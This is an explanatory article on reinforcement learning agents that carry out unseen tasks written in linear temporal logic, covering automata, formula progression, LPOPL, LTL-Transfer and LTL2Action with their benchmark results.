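# Reinforcement learning agents that follow unseen logical task specifications

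## Tasks written as formulas, and what it means to solve an unseen one

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as the program that steers a robot, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Usually a designer writes a reward function for one task, and the agent learns only that task. Abate, De Giacomo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions* that even a small change, such as a new list of items for a warehouse robot to collect, then means training again. Several research groups have therefore trained agents that receive the task as an input written in a formal language and can carry out tasks they never met in training.

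Most of this work uses linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977 for reasoning about computer programs. A task written in such a language, called a specification, has an exact meaning, so a program can check whether the agent's run satisfied it and assign the reward without a human judge. Vaezipoor, Li and colleagues (2021) stress in *LTL2Action* that a short grammar can generate any number of training tasks, whereas instructions in English need a large hand-built set of sentences with a reward function for each.

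### The environment and the agent

The standard model of the agent's environment is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability P(s′ | s, a) of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, a distribution over initial states, a reward function and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the probability of the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. The agent does not know the transition probabilities, so it has to learn from experience.

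A policy π gives a probability distribution over actions for each state. Following the policy produces a trajectory of states, actions and rewards. The trajectory's return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, so later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.998, a reward of 1 adds about 0.67 to the return if it comes after 200 steps, and about 0.45 after 400.

The value function V(s) of a policy is the expected return when the agent starts in state s and follows the policy. The Q-function Q(s, a) is the expected return when the agent first takes action a in s and then follows the policy. Averaging Q(s, a) over the policy's action probabilities in s gives V(s). An agent that has the Q-function of an optimal policy can act optimally by taking the action with the highest Q-value in each state.

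Two environments recur throughout this literature, both from Vaezipoor and colleagues. LetterWorld is a 7×7 grid with 12 letters, each on two squares. The agent sees the whole grid from its own position and moves up, down, left or right. If it steps over an edge, it reappears on the opposite side. An episode lasts at most 75 steps. ZoneEnv is a walled plane with eight circular zones, two in each of four colours, which *One Subgoal at a Time* (2025) lists as blue, green, magenta and yellow. The agent uses continuous actions to steer and accelerate a small robot, and has up to 1,000 steps.

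*Jaxolotl* (Jackermeier, Cloete and Abate, 2026), a benchmark suite that reimplements both environments, gives exact dimensions for ZoneEnv. The plane measures 6.6 by 6.6 metres, the zones have a radius of 0.4 metres, and their centres lie at least 1.1 metres apart, so no two zones overlap. The robot senses the zones through a simulated lidar, which divides the surroundings into 16 directions. For each colour and direction, it returns a signal that fades exponentially with the distance to the nearest zone of that colour. These readings make up 64 of the 69 numbers the agent observes, and the other five describe its own motion. Both environments draw a new layout for every episode, so an agent cannot memorize a route.

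### Propositions and linear temporal logic

A formula refers to a finite set of propositions rather than to coordinates or lidar readings. Propositions are basic facts about the environment that are true or false at each step, such as "the robot is in a blue zone" (blue for short). The set of propositions true at one step is called an assignment. Four colours give 2⁴ = 16 assignments in principle, but the zones are disjoint, so only five can occur, one for each colour plus the empty one. In LetterWorld, only 13 of 4,096 assignments can occur for the same reason.

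The labelling function L connects the two levels by mapping each environment state to its assignment. Vaezipoor and colleagues describe it as a collection of event detectors. It is easy to compute in a simulator. *SpecRLBench*, another benchmark (Guo, İşik and colleagues, 2026), compares the robot's position with the regions. Outside a simulator, an accurate labelling function is a strong assumption. Jackermeier and colleagues list one, with access to privileged state information, among the requirements of all six methods they implement. If a detector missed a yellow zone, the agent would have a false record of its progress.

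LTL combines propositions with the ordinary connectives ¬ (not), ∧ (and) and ∨ (or), and with operators that refer to time:

| Formula | Meaning | Example in ZoneEnv |
|---|---|---|
| X φ | φ holds at the next step | X blue: in blue one step from now |
| φ U ψ | ψ holds at some step, and φ at every step before it | ¬yellow U blue: reach blue, with no yellow on the way |
| F φ | φ holds at some step, now or later | F green: reach green eventually |
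| G φ | φ holds at every step from now on | G ¬yellow: never touch yellow |

Only the operators X and U are basic. F φ is shorthand for "true U φ", and G φ for ¬F ¬φ. "Until" requires its right-hand side to hold eventually, so a robot that avoids yellow forever but never reaches blue has not satisfied ¬yellow U blue. The left-hand side has to hold only before that moment, so the robot may drive through yellow after reaching blue.

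Because formulas nest, a few symbols can express order and changing prohibitions. F (blue ∧ F green) means blue and later green, while F blue ∧ F green leaves the order open. The following formula will serve as the running task:

¬yellow U (blue ∧ (¬yellow U green))

The robot must reach a blue zone and then a green one, without touching yellow until it has finished. *DeepLTL* (Jackermeier and Abate, 2024) includes a similar test formula, in which the colour to avoid is green, the first target is blue or magenta, and the second is yellow.

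### The running task as an automaton

A finite automaton expresses the same task as a small diagram of progress. It has a finite set of states, a start state, one or more accepting states, and a transition function δ that gives the next state for each present state and assignment. The running task needs four:

- *Start.* A step in blue leads to "blue reached" and a step in yellow to "failed". Anything else, including a visit to green, changes nothing.
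- *Blue reached.* A step in green leads to "done" and a step in yellow to "failed". Anything else, including a second visit to blue, changes nothing.
- *Done.* This is the accepting state, and no later event leads out of it.
- *Failed.* No later event leads out of this one either.

The diagram is this simple because the zones are disjoint. If a blue and a green zone overlapped, a single step into the overlap would satisfy both parts, and the automaton would need an arrow directly from "start" to "done".

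Suppose the robot stands in open space with a blue zone on its left and a green zone on its right. It should turn left if it has not yet been to blue, and right if it has. The environment state can be the same in both cases, including every lidar reading, so a policy that takes only this state as input must behave the same way in both and will be wrong in one of them. Whether the robot should be rewarded for entering green also depends on the history, which breaks the Markov property that the standard algorithms rely on.

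Adding the automaton state to the input solves this problem. The product of an MDP and an automaton is a larger MDP whose states are pairs (s, q), with s the environment state and q the automaton state. At each step the environment moves according to P, and the automaton moves to δ(q, L(s)). A reward of 1 for reaching "done" and −1 for reaching "failed" now depends only on the current pair and the step taken from it, so a policy without any other memory can be optimal. The product doesn't have to be constructed in full. Jackermeier and Abate keep q in a variable and update it from the propositions they observe. Formula progression serves the same purpose by rewriting the formula after each step into what remains to be satisfied. Once the robot has reached blue, for example, the running task becomes ¬yellow U green.

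### Tasks without end

The running task is a finite-horizon task because a finite run can complete it. Adding G ¬yellow would make it an infinite-horizon task. A single touch of yellow would still prove failure, but no finite run could prove success, because the robot could always touch yellow later. Patrolling is also an infinite-horizon task. The formula G F blue ∧ G F green requires the robot to visit both colours infinitely often. A finite automaton cannot express this because it judges a run by the state in which the run ends.

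Büchi automata look like finite automata but accept an infinite run when it visits an accepting state infinitely often. The usual choice in reinforcement learning is the limit-deterministic Büchi automaton (LDBA), whose states are split into two parts, with all the accepting states in the second. The automaton can move from the first part to the second only by an ε-transition, a jump that takes no environment step.

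The formula (F G green) ∨ F blue, adapted from an example in Jackermeier and Abate to use colours, requires the agent either to stay in green forever from some point on or to visit blue at least once. The automaton moves from its initial state to an accepting state as soon as blue is true, and stays there. From the initial state, it can also jump at any time to another accepting state, from which it accepts only runs where green is true at every step. The agent can choose this jump as an extra action, which commits it to staying in green from then on. The automaton needs something like this jump because no record of the past can show that the agent has entered green for the last time.

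Every LTL formula can be translated into an LDBA, and finite automata are a special case in which the accepting state loops on itself. Abate and colleagues give two reasons for preferring LDBAs to other automata for infinite runs. First, the LDBA acceptance condition converts naturally into rewards, with a reward of 1 for each visit to an accepting state. Such a conversion is impossible for the Rabin condition and impractical for parity conditions. Second, with the standard translations, an agent can make the jumps itself without losing optimality.

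### The objective

With these pieces in place, the aim takes one line. Let D be a probability distribution over formulas, and let π(· | φ) be the policy when its task is φ. The best policy is

π* = arg max over π of E[ Pr(π(· | φ) satisfies φ) ], with φ drawn from D.

The objective is to maximize the probability of satisfying a formula, averaged over formulas. For finite-horizon tasks, experimenters estimate this by the success rate over many episodes. No experiment can observe an infinite run, so for infinite-horizon tasks they usually count visits to accepting states in an episode of fixed length. This measures how often the agent reaches those states, not the probability that it satisfies the formula. A policy can also have a high average and still fail one particular formula every time.

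Training with discounted reward optimizes a slightly different objective. Jackermeier and Abate illustrate the difference with a choice between two actions. The first always leads to a cycle that visits an accepting state every other step. The second leads with probability 0.99 to a path that visits one at every step, and otherwise to a dead end. Only the first is certain to satisfy the specification, but the second has the higher return for practically every γ. With γ = 0.9, the returns are about 5.3 for the first and 9.9 for the second.

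Eventual discounting fixes this by discounting only the visits to accepting states, not the steps between them. The policy that maximizes return then has a satisfaction probability within 2 log(1/γ) · O of the best possible, where O is the largest expected number of accepting visits, over all policies, on runs that fail the task. If O is finite, this bound goes to zero as γ approaches 1. But eventual discounting does not reward speed, so a robot that reaches green after ten steps gets no more reward than one that takes nine hundred. Jackermeier and Abate therefore discount every step in their experiments to get faster policies, and accept that these may be slightly less reliable.

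"Zero-shot" means that the agent must act on a new formula without further learning, but how new the formula is varies widely. In LetterWorld, Vaezipoor and colleagues draw reach-and-avoid tasks from a grammar with more than 970 million formulas, so the agent has almost certainly never seen a freshly drawn formula, though it has seen others of the same kind. Their ZoneEnv tasks consist of one or two nested "until" clauses in which no colour occurs twice. With four colours, that makes only 12 + 24 = 36 formulas, and an agent can see all of them many times in training. The running task is not among them because yellow occurs in it twice. An out-of-distribution formula is one that differs from the training formulas in a stated respect, and the running task is a mild case. Longer formulas, deeper nesting and new combinations of propositions are harder cases.

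### Two strategies

One way to meet the objective is to train a specification-conditioned policy, a single network that takes both the environment state and a representation of the task as input. For one fixed task, the representation is not a problem because a designer can train a separate sub-policy for each automaton state, but this doesn't work when every new formula has its own automaton. *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues, 2026) identifies the choice of representation as the key difficulty, because it must suit learning and let the policy generalize to automaton states not seen in training. The network may receive the formula's syntax, the automaton, or only the next goal and what to avoid until it is reached.

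The other way is composition. The agent learns value functions for a few skills, such as reaching each colour, and a fixed operation combines them into the value function of a new task. For "blue or green", an obvious candidate is the larger of the two Q-values for each state and action. No network has to interpret an unfamiliar formula, but the operation gives the correct values only under certain conditions. Some methods meet those conditions by learning extended Q-functions, which record the value of reaching each goal separately.

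Sequences are difficult to handle by composition, and also with policies conditioned on one subgoal at a time. In the running task, a skill for reaching blue will normally head for the blue zone it can reach fastest, even if the other one is right beside a green zone and would make the whole trip shorter. This behaviour is myopic, meaning that it pursues the current subgoal without regard to later ones. Here it only makes the trip longer, but the agent would fail a task in which its first choice made the second target unreachable.

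## Learning many formulas at once by sharing their parts

*Teaching Multiple Tasks to an RL Agent using LTL* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2018) presented LPOPL (LTL Progression for Off-Policy Learning), an early method that avoids myopia on the tasks it trains on. LPOPL learns a separate Q-function for each possible remainder of a training task as the agent works through it, and tasks with the same remainder share a Q-function. LPOPL can't handle most unseen formulas, but a later method, LTL-Transfer, reuses LPOPL's policies for that purpose.

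### Rewriting the formula after each step

Fahiem Bacchus and Froduald Kabanza developed formula progression for planning in the 1990s. If prog(σ, φ) stands for what remains of φ after a step with assignment σ, the rules are short:

| Formula | Result of progressing it through σ |
|---|---|
| a proposition p | true if p is in σ, otherwise false |
| ¬φ | ¬prog(σ, φ) |
| φ₁ ∧ φ₂ | prog(σ, φ₁) ∧ prog(σ, φ₂), and likewise for ∨ |
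| X φ | φ |
| φ₁ U φ₂ | prog(σ, φ₂) ∨ (prog(σ, φ₁) ∧ (φ₁ U φ₂)) |

The last rule covers the two ways to satisfy an "until" formula. Either the right-hand side holds now, or the left-hand side holds now and the whole formula must hold at the next step. A run satisfies a formula from step i exactly when it satisfies the progressed formula from step i + 1.

The running task φ is ¬yellow U (blue ∧ ψ), where ψ is its second half, ¬yellow U green. In open space, blue is false, so the right-hand side progresses to false. Yellow is also false, so ¬yellow progresses to true. The rule gives false ∨ (true ∧ φ), which is φ. A step in yellow gives false ∨ (false ∧ φ), which is false, so the task has failed.

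A step in blue takes a little more work:

- The proposition blue progresses to true.
- ψ progresses to false ∨ (true ∧ ψ), which is ψ, because the robot is in neither green nor yellow.
- The right-hand side, blue ∧ ψ, therefore progresses to ψ.
- The left-hand side progresses to true, so φ carries over as an alternative.

The result is ψ ∨ φ, or in full:

(¬yellow U green) ∨ (¬yellow U (blue ∧ (¬yellow U green)))

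The second half of this formula is redundant, because any run that satisfies it avoids yellow until blue and then until green, and so also satisfies the first half. Removing it leaves ¬yellow U green. A later step in green turns this into true. The formulas φ, ψ, true and false correspond to the automaton states "start", "blue reached", "done" and "failed".

Simplification matters because LPOPL learns one Q-function per distinct formula. If the constants were left in, even a step in open space would produce a new, longer formula, and the list would never end. Removing only constants and exact repetitions would make the list finite here, but would prevent sharing. For example, a second task φ′ with magenta in place of blue would become ψ ∨ φ′ after its first target. This looks different from ψ ∨ φ, although both mean ψ, so the agent would need four Q-functions for the two tasks instead of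 three and would learn the way to green twice. Toro Icarte and colleagues rely on the full simplification in their example, where F (b ∧ F c) becomes F c once b is true, whereas the rules applied literally give F c ∨ F (b ∧ F c).

### One Q-function for each remainder

Before training, LPOPL collects the formulas it will need. It starts with the training tasks, progresses each through every possible assignment, and adds any result other than true or false. It repeats this with the new formulas until no more appear. For φ and φ′, the final set is φ, φ′ and ψ. The method needs finite-horizon tasks, which logicians call co-safe.

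In each episode the agent pursues one training task and progresses its formula at every step. It usually takes the action with the highest value under the Q-function of the current remainder, and sometimes a random one in order to explore. After moving from s to s′ by action a, it updates all the Q-functions in the set, including those of tasks it is not pursuing. For a formula χ that progresses to χ′ in s′, the update is

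Q_χ(s, a) ← Q_χ(s, a) + α [ r + γ max over a′ of Q_χ′(s′, a′) − Q_χ(s, a) ],

where α is the learning rate and r is 1 if χ′ is true and 0 otherwise. If χ′ is true or false, or s′ is a dead end, there is no future to value and the term with γ drops out.

This is off-policy learning, because the agent learns about one policy from actions that another policy chose. Suppose the robot crosses green on its way to blue. This step leaves φ unchanged but completes ψ, so Q_ψ moves towards 1. When the robot then enters blue, φ progresses to ψ, and the update for Q_φ uses the value of the new position under Q_ψ. Everything the agent has learned about reaching green safely, in any episode, therefore improves its estimate for φ. The same happens for φ′ when the robot enters magenta.

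The link from Q_φ to Q_ψ also removes the myopia. Suppose one blue square is 3 steps from the agent and 12 from green, and another is 5 steps from the agent and 2 from green. With γ = 0.9, the first route has a return of 0.9¹⁴ ≈ 0.23 and the second 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53. An agent with a separate skill for reaching blue would choose the nearer square. LPOPL learns to choose the farther one, because the value of entering a blue square depends on how far that square is from green.

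LPOPL converges to an optimal policy for every training task if the agent stores its Q-values in a table. Toro Icarte and colleagues prove this by showing that the updates amount to ordinary Q-learning on the product of the environment and the progressed formulas. The proof doesn't apply to neural networks, which they use in their experiments. In the worst case, the number of remainders grows exponentially with the length of the formula. For example, a task to visit ten places in any order leaves a different remainder for each non-empty subset of places still to visit, 1,023 in all. Toro Icarte and colleagues report that they did not see this growth in practice, and suggest updating only a sample of the Q-functions if it occurs.

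*Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2018) applies the same kind of sharing to reward machines, which are finite automata that specify a reward function. This method also converges to an optimal policy in the tabular case.

### Ten tasks in a Minecraft-like grid

The 2018 experiments used small grid maps where an agent gathers materials and uses workshops. The agent learned ten tasks, such as making a bed by getting wood, using the toolshed, getting grass and using the workbench. Five maps were random. The other five were the worst of 1,000 for a myopic agent, where solving each subtask optimally fell furthest short of solving the whole task optimally.

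Toro Icarte and colleagues compared LPOPL with three baselines, all built on deep Q-networks, which approximate Q-functions with neural networks. DQN-L trained one network per task on the environment state and the progressed formula. HRL-E learned one skill per proposition and a controller to choose among them. HRL-L did the same but ruled out skills that could not advance the formula. Each method ran three times per map, for 100,000 training steps.

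On the fixed sequences, LPOPL reached the optimal reward on all ten tasks, while HRL-L converged to slower solutions, especially on the five adversarial maps. LPOPL learned 27 Q-functions and HRL-L learned 8 skills, yet LPOPL improved about as fast at the start. A second test removed orderings that the tasks didn't need, such as whether grass comes before or after wood. LPOPL now had 34 Q-functions and again reached the optimum, which was 8% higher than before because the agent could choose the better order. A third test also required the agent to be in the shelter at night, which made the tasks much harder, but LPOPL still did best.

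These results support the claim about myopia, at least on small maps, though the authors leave open whether the advantage would last in more complex environments. The agent was tested only on the ten tasks it had trained on, so the results provide no evidence about unseen formulas. Pannacci, Fanti and colleagues (2026) note in *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization* that LPOPL does not generalize to unseen tasks. An agent trained on the running task can carry out ¬yellow U green without further learning, since that formula is in its set. But it has no Q-function for ¬yellow U (green ∧ (¬yellow U blue)), which is the same task with the order of blue and green reversed.

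### Reusing policies for formulas outside the set

The reverse task requires little that is new, only a safe way to reach green and then a safe way to reach blue. *LTL-Transfer* (Liu, Shah and colleagues, 2024) uses this by separating learned policies from the formulas they were learned for. It first trains LPOPL on a set of tasks, then labels each policy by its effect on its task's automaton.

The label consists of a condition e₁, which describes the assignments that leave the automaton in its current state, and a condition e₂, which describes those that trigger a particular transition. A skill with this label is supposed to keep e₁ true until it makes e₂ true. A policy may trigger different transitions from different starting points, so Liu and colleagues run it repeatedly from every cell of the grid and record how often each transition follows. One policy can therefore yield several skills,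 each with a success probability for every cell.

Given a new formula, the agent builds the automaton and deletes every transition that no skill matches. If no path to an accepting state remains, it does not start. Otherwise, it considers the skills that match the first transition on any remaining path to an accepting state, and runs the one most likely to succeed from its current cell. If the automaton has not changed state when the skill ends, the agent discards that skill and tries the next. It gives up when none are left.

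An agent trained only on F axe and F wood can chain the two skills for F (axe ∧ F wood), which asks for an axe and later wood. But it must refuse F wood ∧ (¬wood U axe), which forbids wood before the axe. The axe skill is labeled only "no axe yet, then axe", so its policy may walk through wood on the way. The agent stays where it is even on maps where the policy would avoid wood, because it decides by the label.

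Liu and colleagues tested two rules for deciding whether a skill matches. Under the Constrained rule, every assignment that satisfies e₁ must keep the new automaton in its current state, and every assignment that satisfies e₂ must trigger the intended transition. Under the Relaxed rule, only at least one assignment that satisfies e₁ must keep the automaton in its current state, and at least one that satisfies e₂ must trigger the intended transition. In addition, no assignment that satisfies e₁ or e₂ may lead to the failure state, and none that satisfies e₂ may keep the automaton in its current state. The Relaxed rule therefore allows a skill to trigger a transition other than the intended one, but not one to the failure state.

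The tests used four 19×19 maps with nine types of object. There were 50 training tasks, and 100 unseen tasks of each of five types:

- *Hard* tasks forbid b before a, as in ¬b U a.
- *Soft* tasks require b at some point after a but allow earlier visits, as in F (a ∧ F b).
- *Strictly soft* tasks are the same, except that b must come at a later step than a.
- *No-orders* tasks are plain lists of things to visit.
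- *Mixed* tasks combine the three kinds of ordering.

With the Relaxed rule and mixed training tasks, the agent completed all 300 soft, strictly soft and no-orders tasks and over 95% of the mixed ones. It had the most difficulty with hard tasks. Overall, the paper reports that the agent completed over 90% of 100 challenging unseen tasks. It never violated a constraint. LPOPL alone did worse than choosing actions at random, because it did not attempt formulas outside its set.

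LTL-Transfer's perfect score on the 300 easier tasks is weak evidence for the method, because no action the agent takes in them can make success impossible. LTL2Action, which uses a neural network to process the formula, was nearly perfect on them too. On the other two types of task, LTL2Action succeeded less often than LTL-Transfer and violated constraints about as often as random actions did. However, Liu and colleagues trained it on the same 50 formulas as LTL-Transfer, whereas Vaezipoor and colleagues designed it for training on task sets with up to 10³⁹ members. The comparison shows that LTL-Transfer needs far fewer training tasks, but gives little evidence of how well LTL2Action performs with the training it was designed for.

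### What refusal costs

Under the Relaxed rule, refusing unsafe skills caused the agent to fail fewer than a tenth of the challenging tasks after it had trained on 50 tasks. Most of these failures happened after the agent had tried every safe skill without making progress, so it can abandon a task partway through as well as decline it at the start.

The Constrained rule has a much larger drawback, and some of its refusals don't prevent any violation. In one example, an agent trained on five formulas received the task F workbench ∧ F grass ∧ F axe, which forbids nothing. It refused because no learned skill was guaranteed to reach one of the three objects without touching the other two first. Picking up grass on the way to the workbench would have been harmless, even useful. Under the Relaxed rule, the agent completed the task.

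Coverage also depends on which prohibitions the training included. In a first robot trial, Liu, Shah and colleagues (2022) trained a robot on only two tasks: fetching a book before going to one desk, and fetching juice before going to another. Of ten new tasks, the robot could do the eight that asked for deliveries in a given order. It refused the other two, which also forbade visiting any later stop early. Its skill for fetching the book was guaranteed to avoid the first desk, but not the juice or the second desk. A safe route may still have existed, but none of the robot's skills was labeled as guaranteeing one.

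In the 2022 experiments, no type of training task proved best, even though the hard tasks contain the prohibitions. This is probably because plain lists also produce labels with prohibitions. While F grass ∧ F axe is incomplete, reaching either object changes the automaton, so the label of a skill for reaching grass first excludes the axe until the agent reaches the grass.

The later robot trial used Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm, in a room divided into 31 cells. After 20 training tasks in simulation, Liu and colleagues transferred the skills to 100 new tasks and ran 50 of them on the robot, all successfully. The learned skills only chose which cell to go to next, while off-the-shelf software handled walking and grasping. In simulation, success fell by only about 3% when the probability of slipping rose from 0 to 0.4. But the matching rules check labels, and a robot that slips can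 violate the condition a label states, so the rules alone aren't enough to determine whether a guarantee still holds when a skill is reused.

LTL-Transfer also loses the optimality that LPOPL had on its training tasks. The agent picks skills by their chance of success, not by the length of the whole route, and a reused policy remains tuned to its old task. A policy that learned to reach blue as the first half of "blue, then green" will favour a blue zone near green even when the new task requires going to magenta next. Liu and colleagues propose long-term planning and further adjustment of the skills to get optimal solutions.

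## Neural networks that read the formula's syntax

LPOPL and LTL-Transfer store separate policies for different formulas or labels, so they may have no policy that matches an unfamiliar formula. A single network that takes the formula as input can at least attempt any formula, and it can learn from thousands of training tasks. Two early designs of this kind take their structure from the formula's parse tree. Newer methods have since superseded both, and re-tests by Jackermeier and Abate in 2025 and Jackermeier and colleagues in 2026 found that the later design, LTL2Action, performed well below newer methods.

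A parse tree shows how a formula is built, with the propositions at the ends of the branches. The tree for the running task, ¬yellow U (blue ∧ (¬yellow U green)), has nine nodes, with the outer U as the root. Its left branch is ¬ with yellow below it. Its right branch is ∧, which joins blue to the inner U, and the inner U joins a second ¬yellow to green.

### A network in the shape of the formula

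In *Encoding formulas as deep networks*, Kuo, Katz and Barbu (2020) build a new network for each formula by putting a small recurrent network, or module, at each node of the tree. Each operator and each proposition has its own module. The running task has nine nodes but needs only six modules: U, ¬, ∧, yellow, blue and green. All U nodes share the same weights, even across formulas, but each node has its own memory.

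At every step, a separate network extracts features of the robot's surroundings and passes them to each module. Each parent module also sends its children a summary of its current state, and each child sends back a summary of its new state. The root's state determines the action probabilities and an estimate of the value. Nobody tells the agent what U means, but Kuo and colleagues expect the U module to learn its meaning because the agent has to earn reward on thousands of different formulas with the same weights.

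During training, the agent's rewards come from an automaton that it cannot see. The agent receives 0.1 for a permitted step, or less if it stays in the same automaton state, 1 for reaching an accepting state, and −1 for a violation. It starts with short formulas and moves on to longer ones.

In the first test, Symbol, the agent chooses which of five symbols are true at each of 15 steps, with no map to navigate. Most random formulas accepted almost any sequence, so Kuo and colleagues discarded every formula that more than 0.0001% of sequences satisfy. The second test, Craft, is a 7×7 Minecraft-like grid with resources and workshops. Here most random formulas were impossible to satisfy, because the agent needs time to get anywhere. Kuo and colleagues therefore replaced each proposition p with "get closer to p until p", and gave the agent its distance to p as an extra input.

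They trained on 10,000 formulas in Symbol and 4,000 in Craft, and compared the full network with two simpler agents. One received the formula as a single vector from an ordinary recurrent encoder, and the other never saw the formula at all. The table gives the percentage of formulas that each agent carried out without any error:

| Formulas | Symbol: full network | Symbol: single vector | Symbol: no formula | Craft: full network | Craft: single vector | Craft: no formula |
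|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training formulas | 97 | 65 | 12 | 73 | 54 | 43 |
| New, up to 10 elements | 90 | 74 | 15 | 67 | 59 | 48 |
| New, 10–15 elements | 60 | 39 | 10 | 52 | 36 | 38 |
| New, 15–20 elements | 39 | 23 | 12 | 57 | 31 | 31 |

The Symbol results are good evidence that the tree structure helps with new formulas of familiar length. The 67% success rate in Craft is less impressive, since an agent that ignored its instructions succeeded 48% of the time. Cutting the number of training formulas from 10,000 to 1,000 lowered success on new Symbol formulas from 90% to 65%. Kuo and colleagues fitted a logarithmic curve to these results and predicted near-perfect success at about 24,000 formulas. But a logarithmic curve keeps rising past 100%, so it is a weak basis for predicting success rates near 100%.

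Kuo, Katz and Barbu (2021) tried the design on a simulated Fetch robot arm in *Compositional RL Agents That Follow Language Commands in Temporal Logic*. The arm had to move three coloured blocks into and out of a tray in a given order. On its eight training formulas, the agent succeeded 36% of the time when it had to move one block and 12% when it had to move two. It did about as well on new one-block formulas but much worse on new two-block formulas. The arm often knocked another block out of place, sometimes off the table, and could not recover. With so few formulas and such low success even in training, the experiment provides little evidence about generalization and mostly shows how hard the control problem was.

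### The objection about memory

Kuo's network receives the original formula throughout the episode, even after the robot has visited blue, so the modules must store the visit in memory. Vaezipoor and colleagues object that this requires a non-stationary policy, one whose actions depend on the history as well as the current state and formula. The agent faces a partially observable problem, which is much harder in theory. Algorithms can solve a known MDP in polynomial time, whereas the general partially observable problem is undecidable.

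Vaezipoor and colleagues instead propose LTL2Action, which progresses the formula after every step and gives the policy only the remainder. They prove that the best policy with this input achieves as much expected return as the best policy that sees the whole history. The theorem covers the formulas in the training set and all their remainders. It does not show that a neural network will find the best policy, or that the policy will work for other formulas.

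Progression has the drawback of needing the labelling function at every step, even after training. Kuo and colleagues point out in their 2021 paper that their agent uses event detectors only to compute rewards during training, which is why they did not compare the two systems directly. Their design might therefore suit a robot working outside the simulator without reliable detectors, but neither group tested that case.

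### LTL2Action and its graph encoder

Unlike LPOPL, LTL2Action uses one policy for all remainders. One network processes the observation, a second turns the remaining formula into a vector, and a third uses both outputs to choose an action. All three learn together by proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that improves a policy in steps of limited size.

For the second network, Vaezipoor and colleagues use a relational graph convolutional network, which works on graphs with several types of edge. They turn the parse tree into a graph by pointing every edge from child to parent and adding a loop from each node to itself. The four edge types are loops, edges to a one-part operator such as ¬, and edges from the left or right part of a two-part operator such as U. The left and right types must differ because otherwise "yellow until blue" would produce the same graph as "blue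 until yellow".

Each node v has a vector x_v, which starts as a code for its symbol. In each round of message passing, every node multiplies the vectors it receives by a weight matrix for the type of edge, adds them up and applies the function tanh. In the first round, the nodes of the running task compute the following:

- *Yellow, blue and green:* tanh(W_loop x_v), as nothing lies below them.
- *Each ¬:* tanh(W_loop x_¬ + W_unary x_yellow).
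- *Inner U:* tanh(W_loop x_U + W_left x_¬ + W_right x_green).
- *The conjunction ∧:* tanh(W_loop x_∧ + W_left x_blue + W_right x_U).
- *Outer U:* tanh(W_loop x_U + W_left x_¬ + W_right x_∧).

The two U nodes started with the same vector, but after the first round their vectors differ. The root's vector so far reflects only the pattern "not something, until something and something". The second round adds information from the outer yellow, blue and the inner U, the third from green and the inner ¬, and the fourth from the inner yellow. The root's vector after the last round represents the whole formula. Once the robot has visited blue, only ¬yellow U green is left, and two rounds are enough to cover it.

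LTL2Action always uses eight rounds, using the same four matrices in each, so symbols more than eight edges from the root have no effect. In a long chain of nested "until" clauses like the running task, each target lies two edges deeper than the one before, so the encoder covers the next four. Vaezipoor and colleagues saw no harm from this limit. As the agent completes early targets, progression removes them and later ones move closer to the root.

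### Pretraining without an environment

An untrained agent has to learn both how to move and what the formulas mean from the same rare rewards. Vaezipoor and colleagues therefore first train the encoder in LTLBootcamp, an environment with a single state. Each action makes one proposition true, and the agent has to progress the formula to true in as few steps as possible. For the running task, the correct actions are "blue" and then "green".

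The actor and critic here have no hidden layers, so most of the learning has to happen in the encoder. Its weights then initialize training in the real environment, as long as the formulas come from the same distribution. Kuo's modules don't allow this transfer because they process observations and the formula together.

Agents with a pretrained encoder learned faster in both LetterWorld and ZoneEnv. Vaezipoor and colleagues show this in learning curves but don't give the number of steps saved. The savings are in steps in these environments, where each step takes more computation than in LTLBootcamp, which has no physics to simulate. Full training took about a day in either environment. Pretraining hardly changed the final results on familiar kinds of formula.

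### Tests on larger formulas

Vaezipoor and colleagues ran their main tests in LetterWorld, using two kinds of task. Avoidance tasks consist of one or two sequences of up to three nested "until" clauses, each with a letter to reach and a letter to avoid. Partially ordered tasks consist of up to four sequences of up to five targets. The agent may interleave these sequences and can fail only by running out of time. They then made the formulas larger than any in training, by either lengthening the sequences or adding more in parallel.

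They compared the graph encoder with a gated recurrent unit (GRU), which processes the formula as a string of symbols. A GRU agent without progression had to remember its progress instead. The myopic agent received no formula. For each letter, it was told only whether reaching it now would advance the task, change nothing or make success impossible. The table shows the average reward per episode, where success counts 1, a violation −1 and a timeout 0:

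| Agent | Avoidance, as in training | Avoidance, length 6 | Avoidance, 3 sequences | Partially ordered, length 15 | Partially ordered, 12 sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph encoder, pretrained | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Graph encoder | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.57 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| GRU with progression | 0.89 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.99 |
| GRU without progression | 0.32 | −0.03 | −0.35 | 0.03 | 0.54 |
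| Myopic agent | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.94 | 0.99 |

Progression raised the GRU agent's reward on familiar avoidance tasks from 0.32 to 0.89. This supports the objection to relying on memory, but it isn't a test of Kuo's design, because the agent without progression did not have a network whose structure matched the formula.

The graph encoder's advantage over the GRU is clearest on longer sequences. It disappears with three parallel avoidance sequences, and the graph encoder without pretraining scored about the same as the GRU and the myopic agent. Training on two sequences may not have been enough for any of the agents to learn the general pattern.

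The pretrained graph agent's advantage over the myopic agent on partially ordered tasks is mostly speed. Both agents completed all the tasks of familiar size, but the graph agent had an average discounted return of 0.48 and the myopic agent 0.40. With the discount factor of 0.94, these returns correspond to runs of about 12 and 15 steps. The agents' success rates differ in a small grid designed to make myopic choices fail. The grid has two rooms, each with a blue square. One room also has a red square and the other a green square, and each door locks once the agent has entered. The task is "blue, then red" or "blue, then green". The myopic agent chose the right room half the time, while LTL2Action learned to succeed every time.

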